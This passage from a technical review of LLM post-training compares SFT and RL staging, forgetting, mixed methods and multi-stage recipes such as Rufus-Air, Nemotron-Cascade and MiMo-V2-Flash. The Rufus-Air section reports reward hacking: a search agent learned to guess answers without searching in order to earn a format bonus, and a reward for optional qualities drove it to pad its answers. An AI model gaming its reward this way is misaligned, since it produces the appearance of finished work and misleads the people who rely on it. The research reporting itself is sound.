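This comparison is closer to a stage ablation than anything Meta published about Llama 4. It fits the over-constraint claim, since training on Glimmer's own answers should change the range of solutions it naturally produces less than more SFT would. But the extra stage also gives Glimmer more guidance from a stronger model, which could improve the results after RL even if exploration stayed the same. A comparison run that used the same compute for further SFT on Muse Spark's answers would help separate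 these explanations.

Glimmer also lets users choose how much it reasons. During RL, Meta divided the answers to each prompt into subgroups and gave each subgroup a length penalty that matched one reasoning strength. *Muse Glimmer 30B* says this may reduce the model's capabilities, because longer reasoning tends to produce better answers.

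## Controlled experiments on supervised data before and after reinforcement learning

Meta and NVIDIA both report that too much SFT can hurt the RL that follows, but neither published the runs behind that view. Other researchers, some at these two companies, have since run experiments that change one stage and hold the others fixed. Nearly all of these experiments use models of 12 billion parameters or fewer, and most train on mathematics alone.

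### Does a stronger SFT model stay ahead after RL?

In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven datasets of mathematics and code answers generated by DeepSeek-R1. The datasets ranged from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples and had a similar spread of answer lengths. Scores rose with dataset size, and adding new prompts helped more than adding answers to the same prompts.

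The NVIDIA group then ran RL on several of these models. Those that scored higher before RL also scored higher afterward, but the gap narrowed considerably, so RL made up for part of the missing SFT data.

The result depends on the sampling temperature. If SFT has made a model's answers too alike for GRPO to compare, raising the temperature restores some variety. Liu and colleagues recommend choosing a temperature that keeps the entropy of the temperature-adjusted probabilities near 0.3. Some of the harm that developers blame on SFT may therefore come from running RL at the wrong temperature for the starting model.

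These runs resemble NVIDIA's work on Llama-Nemotron, where a much stronger model supplied the examples. They are less relevant when a developer is training its best model and so has no such teacher. Training on the larger datasets also took more compute, so the experiment doesn't show that SFT was the best use of it.

### Training too long on the same examples

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested whether a higher score after SFT leads to a higher score after RL. The group, based largely at Meta, trained hundreds of models from Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-Nemo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base. They varied the SFT examples and the number of passes over them, then ran GRPO for three passes over a fixed set of problems. The project used more than a million GPU-hours. The scores below are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks.

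Before RL, models trained for eight passes over the SFT data scored higher than those trained for two. After RL, they were visibly worse, although their SFT had used four times the compute. The Mistral model's SFT score kept rising for up to four passes, but its score after RL stopped rising beyond two. Training on the shortest examples had a similar effect. It raised scores quickly during SFT, but the models gained less from RL than those trained on random examples and finished with significantly lower scores.

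In most of the experiments, two passes over half the examples beat one pass over all of them, both before and after RL.

For Qwen3-4B-Base, by contrast, more SFT examples raised the score before RL but left the final score about the same, and repeated passes lowered the final score. Alibaba had already put a large amount of reasoning text into Qwen3's pre-training, which may have left SFT little to add.

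Kang and colleagues looked for a better way to predict the result of RL and found one in pass@64. If a model gets $c$ of $n$ sampled answers right, the estimate for one problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If the model gets 4 of 256 answers to a problem right, its pass@1 on that problem is 1.6%, but its pass@64 is about 69%. Rare successes like these, which RL can build on, barely raise pass@1 but greatly raise pass@64. The table shows how closely each measure, taken before RL, matched the models' ranking after RL, with a rank correlation of 1 meaning a perfect match.

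| Models compared | Rank correlation: pass@1 | Rank correlation: pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, different amounts of SFT | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Mistral, different amounts of SFT | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Llama, different choices of examples | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Mistral, different choices of examples | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Pass@1 after SFT is still a useful but less reliable guide. One weakness of the study is that each final score is the best of several RL runs and checkpoints, which favours models whose results vary a lot.

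These findings don't necessarily conflict with NVIDIA's. Liu and colleagues enlarged their datasets with new problems and new answers, while the damage that Kang and colleagues found came from repeating examples and choosing them too narrowly. NVIDIA's SFT scores also rose through five passes over the data, but those scores were measured before RL. Together, the studies support using varied SFT data with few repeats. They also somewhat support Meta's decision to remove easy examples before training Llama 4, since the shortest examples tend to be the simplest.

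*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) reports that accuracy on problems unlike the training data peaked early in SFT and then fell, even as accuracy on familiar problems kept rising. RL recovered the lost accuracy in some cases, but not when SFT had gone on too long.

### Dividing a fixed budget

With a fixed compute budget, more SFT leaves less compute for RL. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested this tradeoff in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on synthetic arithmetic problems, which let them control everything the models had seen. Pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations.

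The supervised stage, which they call mid-training, continued next-token training on problems with 11 to 14 operations. RL used problems from the same range. They converted the cost of RL into an equivalent number of supervised tokens:

$$T_{\text{RL}}\approx\frac{5}{3}\,N\,r\,L$$

Here $N$ is the number of problems, $r$ the number of answers to each and $L$ the length of an answer. The factor of 5/3 fits a count in which training on a token takes one unit of compute, and generating it and scoring it under a reference model take about a third of a unit each.

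The experiment compared five splits of the training budget, with 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% going to RL. On new problems with 11 to 14 operations, the models with little or no RL did best, and the one with 20% RL had the highest pass@1. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage had covered, the model with 80% RL did best. On these harder problems, a supervised stage followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8%.

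The compute budgets may not match exactly. If each of the 100 steps in the RL-only run used 1,024 problems with six answers of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about 2.1 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion for the supervised-only run. But extra compute would have helped the RL-only run, so the mismatch wouldn't explain why it did worse.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues varied how often pre-training included very simple problems set in a second context, such as a school instead of a zoo. RL failed to carry the model's skills over to that context when such problems made up 0 or 0.1% of the pre-training data, but succeeded at 1%, even for problems with 20 operations. This supports the basic argument for a cold start, that RL needs something to reinforce, and suggests that a small amount can be enough.

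Percentages from a 100-million-parameter model can't be used to choose the split between SFT and RL for a model thousands of times larger. Increasing the pre-training and post-training budgets may even shift the best split in opposite directions. In the theoretical model in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), better pre-training raises the share of post-training compute that should go to RL, while a larger post-training budget lowers that share for a given level of pre-training. The paper also finds that with a small budget, SFT alone beats RL alone in this model because RL spends too long on an initial plateau.

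All these studies switch from supervised training to RL only once. To judge whether to alternate between the two, we also need to know what happens when supervised training comes after RL.

### What new training makes a model forget

A model that learns a new task can lose skills it already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) measured this forgetting in Llama and Qwen chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks: instruction following (IF-Eval), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown). They then tested it on the other two tasks, as well as on a mathematics benchmark and two safety tests.

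One set of models went through SFT on correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and another through GRPO. Both made two passes over the data. The table gives the change on the trained task and the average loss on the others, in percentage points:

| Model and trained task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IF-Eval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
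| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IF-Eval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT taught instruction following better than GRPO did, but in every case it reduced performance on other tasks far more. Open conversation also got worse after SFT. The Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT on Countdown, but was 42.0% after GRPO on the same task.

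A fall to zero suggests that the model had started to treat every prompt as an arithmetic puzzle, not that it had lost the ability to converse. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a little retraining restored abilities that had seemed forgotten. If that holds for large models, the final RL stage in R1 and Qwen3 could repair some of the damage done by the earlier SFT.

These experiments also make SFT look worse than it would in a commercial recipe. DeepSeek and Alibaba fine-tuned on many kinds of task at once, so their models kept training on most of the important skills. Qwen3-32B lost only about 2 points on AIME after fusion.

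### The KL account of forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer an explanation for the difference. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with RL and dozens with SFT, using different settings, and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between new and old skills. RL improved the new skill with almost no loss of old ones, while even small gains in mathematics with SFT came with a sharp loss of old skills.

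They argue that forgetting depends on how far the model's answers move from those of the starting model $\pi_0$, and that the training method matters only through that distance. They measure it by KL divergence on prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\left[\text{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

A task usually has many correct answers, and the model is already more likely to give some than others. Suppose a model gives the right answer in its usual wording 60% of the time, the right answer in an unusual wording 10% of the time, and a wrong answer 30% of the time. RL samples answers from the model and reinforces the correct ones. If it removes the wrong answers and keeps the ratio between the two wordings, their shares become 86% and 14%. The KL divergence of the new model from the old one is then $\ln(1/0.7)$, or 0.36. SFT on a dataset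 that always uses the unusual wording would also reach full accuracy, but with a divergence of $\ln(1/0.1)$, or 2.30.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, policy-gradient RL converges to the fully correct model closest to where it began. The proof measures closeness by $\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, as in the example above, but they measure forgetting by the reverse, $\text{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$. The two often rise together, but the second would be infinite for a model that never gave any of its old wrong answers.

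Their cleanest evidence comes from a small network that classifies images of digits as odd or even. Any even digit counts as a correct label for an even number, so they could choose among many correct sets of labels. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across methods, while changes in the weights explained 34% to 58%, depending on the measure.

They then calculated the correct labels closest to the starting model's predictions and ran SFT on those. This caused even less forgetting than RL, which is strong evidence that SFT isn't harmful in itself. At least in this network, the amount of forgetting depends on which answers SFT trains on.

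The relationship was weaker in their language models, where KL divergence explained 71% of the variation. They attribute the difference to measurement noise. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites the 96% figure, but the 71% figure is the better guide for language models.

Chen and colleagues found a looser connection. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so one explains about 27% of the variation in the other. Mixing tasks probably weakens the correlation, because longer answers allow larger divergences. But there were exceptions within a single task too. On MMLU, SFT on a larger model's answers moved a 1-billion-parameter Llama model further from its starting point than SFT on its own answers did (a KL divergence of 48.4 compared with 39.3), but caused less forgetting (28.9 points compared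 with 34.6).

KL divergence therefore separates RL from SFT well in these experiments, but doesn't reliably rank different kinds of SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues say they can't explain how a larger shift on the new task disrupts old knowledge, and that the behavior of frontier models is unknown. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, RL also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

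### How fresh the data has to be

GRPO differs from ordinary SFT in several ways, so both groups tried to find out which difference protects old skills. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on science questions. A version of RL that trained only on correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. A preference method that used wrong answers, but took all its data from outside the model, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The protection therefore came from on-policy data, which the model generates itself, rather than from learning from wrong answers. Chen and colleagues removed GRPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model and saw little change, except when they trained Llama models on IF-Eval.

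Training on the model's own answers does not give the same protection against forgetting if they are all generated before training starts. In the MMLU example above, the model that lost 34.6 points had trained on its own correct answers, sampled once before SFT began. With GRPO, the same model lost only 0.3 points. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting from this kind of SFT, but the model then learned less of the new task.

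The result qualifies the argument for Alibaba's use of Qwen3's own reasoning in the fusion stage. SFT on a model's own correct answers initially moves the model in the same direction as outcome RL, but these experiments suggest that this advantage can disappear within two passes over a fixed dataset. Qwen3 had another protection because its fusion data included the mathematics and code that Alibaba wanted to preserve.

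Models can write new answers at the start of each pass through the data instead of for every update. When Chen and colleagues did this with Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, SFT on the new answers matched or beat the accuracy of SFT on the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting.

In the same study, SFT on answers saved during GRPO training came close to GRPO itself, with slightly more forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT on a trained RL model's outputs matched the trade-off that RL had achieved. Both results help explain how DeepSeek could pass R1's reasoning to a fresh copy of the base model through SFT with so little loss. Neither study covered thousands of steps of RL on long chains of thought, and neither used the saved answers to further train the model that had written them.

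*SRFT* (2025) provides the most direct test of SFT after RL, comparing it with the reverse order. Finishing with SFT gave worse results on every benchmark. The model's outputs were close to deterministic after RL, and its entropy levelled off after about 90 steps of SFT. *SRFT* interprets this as a sign that the model had little capacity left to learn from examples.

R1 and Qwen3 both continue with more RL after the second round of SFT. DeepSeek also avoided a nearly deterministic starting point by returning to the base model. The SFT settings in *SRFT* were poor, according to a later replication of its SFT baseline. If *SRFT* used the same settings for SFT after RL, they could explain part of the loss.

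### Combining SFT and RL in one update

Some researchers avoid the question of order by using both methods together. The simplest version adds the two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

*Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025) tried this on mathematics problems with $\lambda=1$, and it did worse than both RL alone and SFT followed by RL. One likely reason is an imbalance between the two signals. SFT trains the model at full strength on every example, even when GRPO gives no signal for a problem, so the combined method is just SFT on those problems.

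More careful methods control when the model sees examples. LUFFY adds an expert's solution to the group of answers that GRPO compares. Suppose a group has seven wrong answers from the model and one correct answer from the expert. The expert's answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38, so the model can learn from a problem it never solves. Every advantage would be zero if the group contained only the model's wrong answers.

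ReLIFT alternates between RL and SFT during training. SRFT uses the SFT and RL losses together in each batch, Prefix-RFT gives the model the start of an expert solution to continue, and HPT chooses between SFT and GRPO according to the model's current accuracy. Their developers reported better results with these methods than with SFT followed by RL.

*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced much of that advantage to software bugs. Training systems often split a large batch into smaller pieces, calculate the gradient for each and add the results. One bug, in a common setup of the DeepSpeed library, passed only the first piece's gradient to the optimizer. With eight pieces per batch, training would have used only one-eighth of the SFT data.

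A second bug, in the OpenRLHF framework, gave each piece equal weight regardless of its length. If one piece had 1,000 answer tokens and another 9,000, each token in the shorter piece counted nine times as much. Fixing both bugs raised an SFT baseline from 48.3 to 54.0, averaged over six benchmarks. The mixed methods ran on different software, so the optimizer bug had weakened only the models they were compared against. The problem in *SRFT* was its learning rate for SFT, which was a tenth of the one that LUFFY and ReLIFT used. The replication scored 48.3 with *SRFT*'s settings and 53.8 with the better settings.

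Limozin and colleagues then compared the methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using about 46,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The mathematics column averages six benchmarks, and the last column averages three tests of science and general knowledge:

| Method | Source of score | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | new runs | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT, then 500 steps of RL | new runs | 57.0 | 59.9 |
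| LUFFY | replication | 46.3 | 58.0 |
| ReLIFT | replication | 48.8 | 56.2 |
| *SRFT* | its developers | 53.2 | 62.5 |
| Prefix-RFT | its developers | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| HPT | its developers | 52.7 | 59.0 |

SFT followed by RL led by 3.8 points in mathematics, but *SRFT* scored higher in the other subjects. The replications of LUFFY and ReLIFT used one random seed each and scored below the published results in mathematics. Even so, LUFFY's published average of 50.1 is well below the 57.0 for SFT followed by RL.

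SFT followed by RL performed best, but it also had more training, because its SFT stage came on top of the 500 steps that every method had. Limozin and colleagues therefore cut its RL to 50 steps. It still beat all the mixed methods in mathematics, and used less compute.

The gap was much larger on Llama-3.1-8B, which was pre-trained on less mathematics. SFT followed by RL averaged 43.7, while the best mixed method averaged 21.5. After SFT, the model already received about 60% of the available reward at the first RL step. The mixed methods began near zero, and LUFFY's reward hardly rose in 500 steps.

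These results strongly support using separate stages when a small model has a much stronger teacher. They apply less clearly to frontier models, which start RL with a higher success rate and have no stronger model to copy. The bugs are also a reason for caution about other small studies that report a weak SFT baseline, especially if they used the affected software after the optimizer bug appeared in September 2024.

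### Is there a compute-matched test of alternation?

No published experiment seems to train a model with SFT, RL, SFT and RL, then compare the result with a single round of SFT and RL at the same total compute. Several studies test parts of the question. Zhang and colleagues match compute but never return to supervised training. *SRFT* tests SFT after RL but doesn't follow it with more RL. Moonshot's ReST experiment compares repeated SFT against RL rather than alternating the two.

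ReLIFT comes closest to the way R1 and Qwen3 were trained, because it alternates between SFT and RL. It scored lower than SFT followed by RL, even when it used more compute. But its SFT examples came from DeepSeek-R1, whereas R1 and Qwen3 learned mostly from their own filtered answers in the later SFT stage. ReLIFT also had no full SFT stage before its first RL phase, so a weak start, rather than the alternation, may explain its lower scores. The scores cover reasoning and knowledge, while DeepSeek and Alibaba returned to SFT largely to improve conversation, instruction following and control of the answer format.

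R1's published figures allow a rough estimate of what a matched test would involve. The large SFT dataset has about 4.3 billion tokens, so two passes cover 8.6 billion. DeepSeek used 512 answers per RL step. If they averaged 6,000 tokens, about the length of the mathematics examples in the SFT data, each step would use as much compute as training on 5.1 million supervised tokens, according to the formula from Zhang and colleagues. The SFT stage would then have used as much compute as 1,700 steps of RL, or about two-thirds of the 2,500 steps that R1's reasoning stage may have had. Including the compute used to sample the SFT data would raise that number. But GPUs generate text less efficiently than they train on it, so a comparison matched by GPU-hours would allow fewer extra RL steps.

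## Two other arrangements: chained RL stages and merged specialist models

Without a compute-matched test of alternation, the recipes developers chose after R1 and Qwen3 are useful indirect evidence. Several developers moved to one of two other designs. In chained RL, a developer runs a single SFT stage, then several RL stages on different kinds of task. In a merged-specialist recipe, the developer trains a separate model for each domain with SFT and RL, then combines their skills in one student model.

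### Rufus-Air: one supervised stage, then seven of RL

Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, describe a chain that Amazon built on GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion parameters. Each stage continues from the previous stage's checkpoint. The table lists the RL stages in order, with one benchmark that each was meant to improve:

| RL stage | Source of the reward | Benchmark | Before | After |
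|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | programs that check answers | GPQA Diamond | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| Coding | unit tests | LiveCodeBench v6 | 68.6 | 75.9 |
| Instruction following | programs and a model as judge | Multi-challenge (long conversations) | 31.1 | 55.8 |
| General agent | a check of the final database state | Tau2-Retail (customer service) | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| Coding agent | unit tests | SWE-bench Verified | 65.6 | 67.8 |
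| Search agent | a model as judge | BrowseComp (web research) | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| Preference RL | a reward model | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 |

The SFT stage before this chain was much larger than a cold start. It used 9 million examples and 27 billion training tokens, about six times as many tokens as R1's large SFT set. Before any RL, the model scored 90.8% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 84.2% for the official post-trained version of GLM-4.5-Air. RL did not improve this score, and the finished model scored 88.3%.

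Amazon ordered the stages mainly by how easily a model could exploit the reward. Reasoning and coding come first because programs check the results. Preference RL comes last because its reward model is the easiest to exploit, and running it late means the model trains on those scores for less time. DeepSeek's 400-step limit on preference rewards in R1 served the same purpose. Instruction following is an exception because it runs third even though it uses a model as judge. Chang and colleagues argue that the model being trained already followed instructions fairly well, so it had little room to exploit the judge.

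Amazon saw this risk in its own runs. In the search stage, the model earned a small bonus for putting its answer in the required format. It learned to earn this by guessing without searching, so Amazon removed the bonus. In the instruction-following stage, rewarding optional qualities as well as required ones made the model write long, redundant answers. These cases show that some rewards need care, but not whether one order of stages works better than another. Chang and colleagues say that earlier experiments and the compute budget shaped the order, and they don't claim it is the best.

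A noisy judge causes another problem because GRPO's division by the standard deviation can enlarge small differences in reward, as it could with R1's language reward. If one answer beats the rest of its group and the rest are tied, it gets the same advantage whether it leads by 1.0 for solving the problem or by 0.1 for partial credit that the judge may have awarded by mistake. When Amazon trained the search agent with and without the division, scores on held-out questions at the compared checkpoints ranged from 49.7 to 58.7 with it and from 55.8 to 64.8 without it.

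### Does a later RL stage build on an earlier one?

Amazon tested stage order once, by starting instruction-following RL from two checkpoints. The gains were larger when the model had already been through reasoning RL than when it came straight from SFT, especially on AdvancedIF, the benchmark with the most complex instructions. In the main run, the AdvancedIF score rose from 45.5 to 62.9. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model needs to reason about several constraints before it can satisfy them all.

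The paper reports which run gained more, but gives no scores for the run that started from SFT. A larger gain doesn't guarantee a higher final score, since the two runs may have started at different levels. The model that had been through reasoning RL also had more training in total. The test therefore supports putting reasoning first, but it doesn't measure how much that order helps.

The order also "does not protect earlier gains", in their words, because every later stage changes the same weights. The coding agent stage raised SWE-bench Verified from 65.6% to 67.8%, but the finished model scored 65.6% again. On Seal-0, a test of web research, the score fell from 54.0% after the search stage to 51.4%. Other scores kept rising after the stage that targeted them. IF-Eval went from 94.5% after the instruction-following stage to 95.4% at the end, and Multi-challenge rose by another 10 points.

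The GPQA scores are harder to interpret. The model scored 73.5% after reasoning RL and 67.9% after coding RL. After instruction-following RL, it scored 71.1% in one evaluation and 73.4% in another. Coding RL may have erased the gains from reasoning RL and later stages restored them, or the scores may be noisy. Amazon did not run the same benchmarks after every stage, so readers can't follow most skills through the whole chain.

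Creative writing is the only reported benchmark on which Rufus-Air scored below the official GLM-4.5-Air, with 53.0% compared with 60.3%. DeepSeek had named creative writing as one of the tasks for which R1 needed SFT, so Rufus-Air may have scored lower because its training never returned to SFT. However, Amazon reports no writing score from before the RL chain, so the SFT data could instead have been weak on writing from the start. The preference stage may also have needed a better reward model.

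### Nemotron-Cascade: preference RL first

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the opposite order. It starts from Qwen3's 8- and 14-billion-parameter base models. After SFT, it runs preference RL, then RL on instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering.

They had first tried running mathematics and code RL before the other stages. They report that mathematics RL works better after preference RL, which makes answers shorter and less repetitive, so more of the model's reasoning fits within the length limit. The mathematics stage then also needs fewer steps. Swapping the order of preference RL and instruction-following RL gave much worse results, though they give no scores for this comparison.

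The table follows the 8-billion-parameter model, which can either reason first or answer directly. The last column also includes the effects of mathematics, code and software engineering RL:

| Benchmark | SFT | Preference RL | Instruction-following RL | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard | 70.0 | 90.1 | 88.0 | 87.9 |
| IF-Eval | 70.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 | 90.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 74.4 | 77.8 | 74.5 | 75.7 |
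| AIME 2025 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 71.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 26.1 | 28.2 | 28.3 | 37.2 |

Preference RL raised the LiveCodeBench score by 10.5 points, although its prompts contained no mathematics or competitive programming. But it lowered the IF-Eval score by 20.7 points. Wang and colleagues say this happened because the prompts resembled those in IF-Eval and the reward model rewarded qualities that can conflict with strict instructions, such as an exact word limit. The next RL stage raised the IF-Eval score above its level before preference RL.

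The drop matters because Wang and colleagues argue that RL resists forgetting. They say this is because the model trains on its own answers, RL rewards good results without forcing particular wording, and most of the rewards favor similar qualities. This fits the smaller experiments by Shenfeld and Chen, in which RL preserved old skills better than SFT. But a model that trains on its own answers can still lose a skill if the new reward works against it. Wang and colleagues name conflicting rewards as the exception, and their IF-Eval scores are a good example.

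Later stages caused smaller losses. The final ArenaHard and MMLU-Pro scores were both about 2 points lower than after preference RL, but still higher than after SFT. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the ArenaHard score fell from 93.1 to 89.5.

NVIDIA limited the conflict by changing the reward. With only a rule-based checker, a badly written summary could earn full marks for staying under 300 words. For models that always reason, NVIDIA therefore used

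$$r_i=\begin{cases}R_{\text{IF}}+\text{sigmoid}(\hat R_{\text{RM}}) & \text{if } R_{\text{IF}}=1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $R_{\text{IF}}$ is 1 if the answer follows every instruction, and $\hat R_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, measured in standard deviations from the group's average. An answer that follows every instruction gets a reward of 1.12 if its score is two standard deviations below average, and 1.88 if its score is two above. An answer that breaks an instruction gets 0, whatever its score.

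Differences between their reward models may partly explain why NVIDIA could put preference RL first when Amazon put it last. NVIDIA's reward model has 72 billion parameters and Amazon's has 8 billion, and NVIDIA found that smaller reward models give more weight to style than to overall quality. NVIDIA also trained on prompts it had already used to train its reward model. It excluded mathematics because including it had lowered scores on the 2025 AIME by about 2%. Even so, the preference stage ran for about 800 steps, twice DeepSeek's limit for R1.

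### What the chains do without

The 8-billion-parameter model is also relevant to Qwen3's second SFT stage, which taught a reasoning model to answer directly. NVIDIA taught its model both to reason and to answer directly before RL, using SFT data that included one answer in each mode for many general prompts. It then split each batch of preference RL evenly between the modes. It also trained a second model on the same reasoning data without the direct answers. After SFT, the combined model scored 72.8% on the 2025 AIME and the reasoning-only model scored 71.6%. After preference RL, they scored 75.0% and 75.1%.

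Developers therefore don't have to return to SFT after RL to combine the two modes, at least for models of this size. Alibaba's order may still have had advantages for its flagships, which had no stronger Qwen model to supply reasoning examples at the start.

Before their RL stages, NVIDIA and Amazon each fine-tuned a base model on text from other developers' reasoning models, which had already been through RL. DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of R1, generated NVIDIA's code answers and much of its software engineering data. Amazon used 17 public datasets, several of which contain answers from R1, Alibaba's QwQ-32B or OpenAI's GPT-OSS. R1's final weights also came from a base model fine-tuned on a reasoning model's text, but DeepSeek had to train that reasoning model itself.

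Chained RL therefore avoids a second SFT stage partly by using the results of someone else's first RL stage. NVIDIA's 14-billion-parameter model still outperformed its source, the 671-billion-parameter R1-0528, on LiveCodeBench v6, scoring 74.6% compared with 73.3%.

### DeepSeek-V3.2: merging specialists through text

A merged-specialist recipe trains its RL models in parallel. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, used six specialists. According to Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, DeepSeek trained each with RL, distilled them through SFT, and finished with a single GRPO stage on a mixture of domains.

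*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) adapts the same pipeline for its specialist models and describes it in more detail. Each specialist goes through initial fine-tuning and then GRPO, with prompts and rewards from its own domain.

V3.2 still alternates between RL and SFT as R1 does, with RL followed by SFT and then more RL, but its SFT data comes from six RL models instead of one. Text is a convenient way to combine these models because no single RL checkpoint has all six sets of skills. One model can learn from six sets of answers, but it can't continue training from six sets of weights unless the developer averages them first.

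### One student with many teachers

Xiaomi introduced a different way to merge specialists in January 2026, with MiMo-V2-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 309 billion parameters. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes three stages:

1. SFT on millions of examples in both reasoning and direct-answer modes.
2. Separate RL runs that produce specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding, search, tool use and safety.
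3. Multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which a student writes its own answers and learns from the specialist for each domain.

The loss has the same form as the one Alibaba used for its small Qwen3 models, except that the teacher now depends on the prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_t \text{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_{T(x)}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)\right]$$

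where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $T(x)$ is the teacher assigned to prompt $x$.

*Micius-Flash* (2026), the report on an engineering model with four specialist teachers, describes a simple way to assign them. Each task has a category label, and the student's whole answer goes to that category's teacher, so only the mathematics teacher affects the update for a mathematics problem. This works less well when a task crosses domains, such as a customer-service request that needs a difficult calculation. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists the decisions that anyone designing such a recipe has to make, including which teacher to use, how much weight to give it and how to handle conflicts between domains.

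Developers can run this training with software built for GRPO. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes it as replacing GRPO's advantage with a separate value for each token:

$$\hat A_t=\log\frac{\pi_{T(x)}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

In the earlier example, a student that has just made an algebra mistake continues the calculation with 90% probability and starts a check with 10%, while the teacher's probabilities are 20% and 80%. If the student samples the token that continues, the advantage is $\ln(0.2/0.9)$, or −1.50. If it samples the token that starts a check, the advantage is $\ln(0.8/0.1)$, or +2.08. Over many samples, the advantage averages −1.15, which is the negative of the KL divergence.

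Using only the sampled token makes this signal noisy. In nine cases out of ten, the student would learn only that continuing was a poor choice, not that the teacher gave checking a higher probability. DeepSeek-V4 instead compares the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. *Micius-Flash* compares probabilities for the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and groups the rest together. It also reverses the KL divergence, which puts more weight on tokens that are likely under the teacher but unlikely under the student.

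Distillation alone gives the student no reason to go past its teacher. Once their probabilities match, every advantage is zero, even on problems the teacher gets wrong. Xiaomi's method can therefore add an outcome reward:

$$\hat A_t^{\text{total}}=\hat A_t+\alpha\,\hat A^{\text{outcome}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the outcome reward. Xiaomi can also use a frozen copy of the student as one of the teachers. On prompts assigned to that copy, the advantages start at zero and pull the student back only if training on other domains has changed its answers.

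### How close the student gets to its teachers

Xiaomi reports the student's scores before and after distillation, along with the best teacher's score on each benchmark. "Self" means that no specialist beat the student's own starting score:

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 (RL) | 94.1 |
| HMMT February 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 (RL) | 84.4 |
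| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 (RL) | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 (RL) | 73.4 |
| Tau2-Bench (customer service) | 75.9 | 79.6 (RL) | 80.3 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 92.7 | 95.0 (RL) | 95.3 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 (SFT) | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 84.7 | 84.7 (self) | 84.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.9 | 84.9 (self) | 84.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 21.2 | 21.2 (self) | 22.1 |
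| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 (self) | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (self) | 86.2 |

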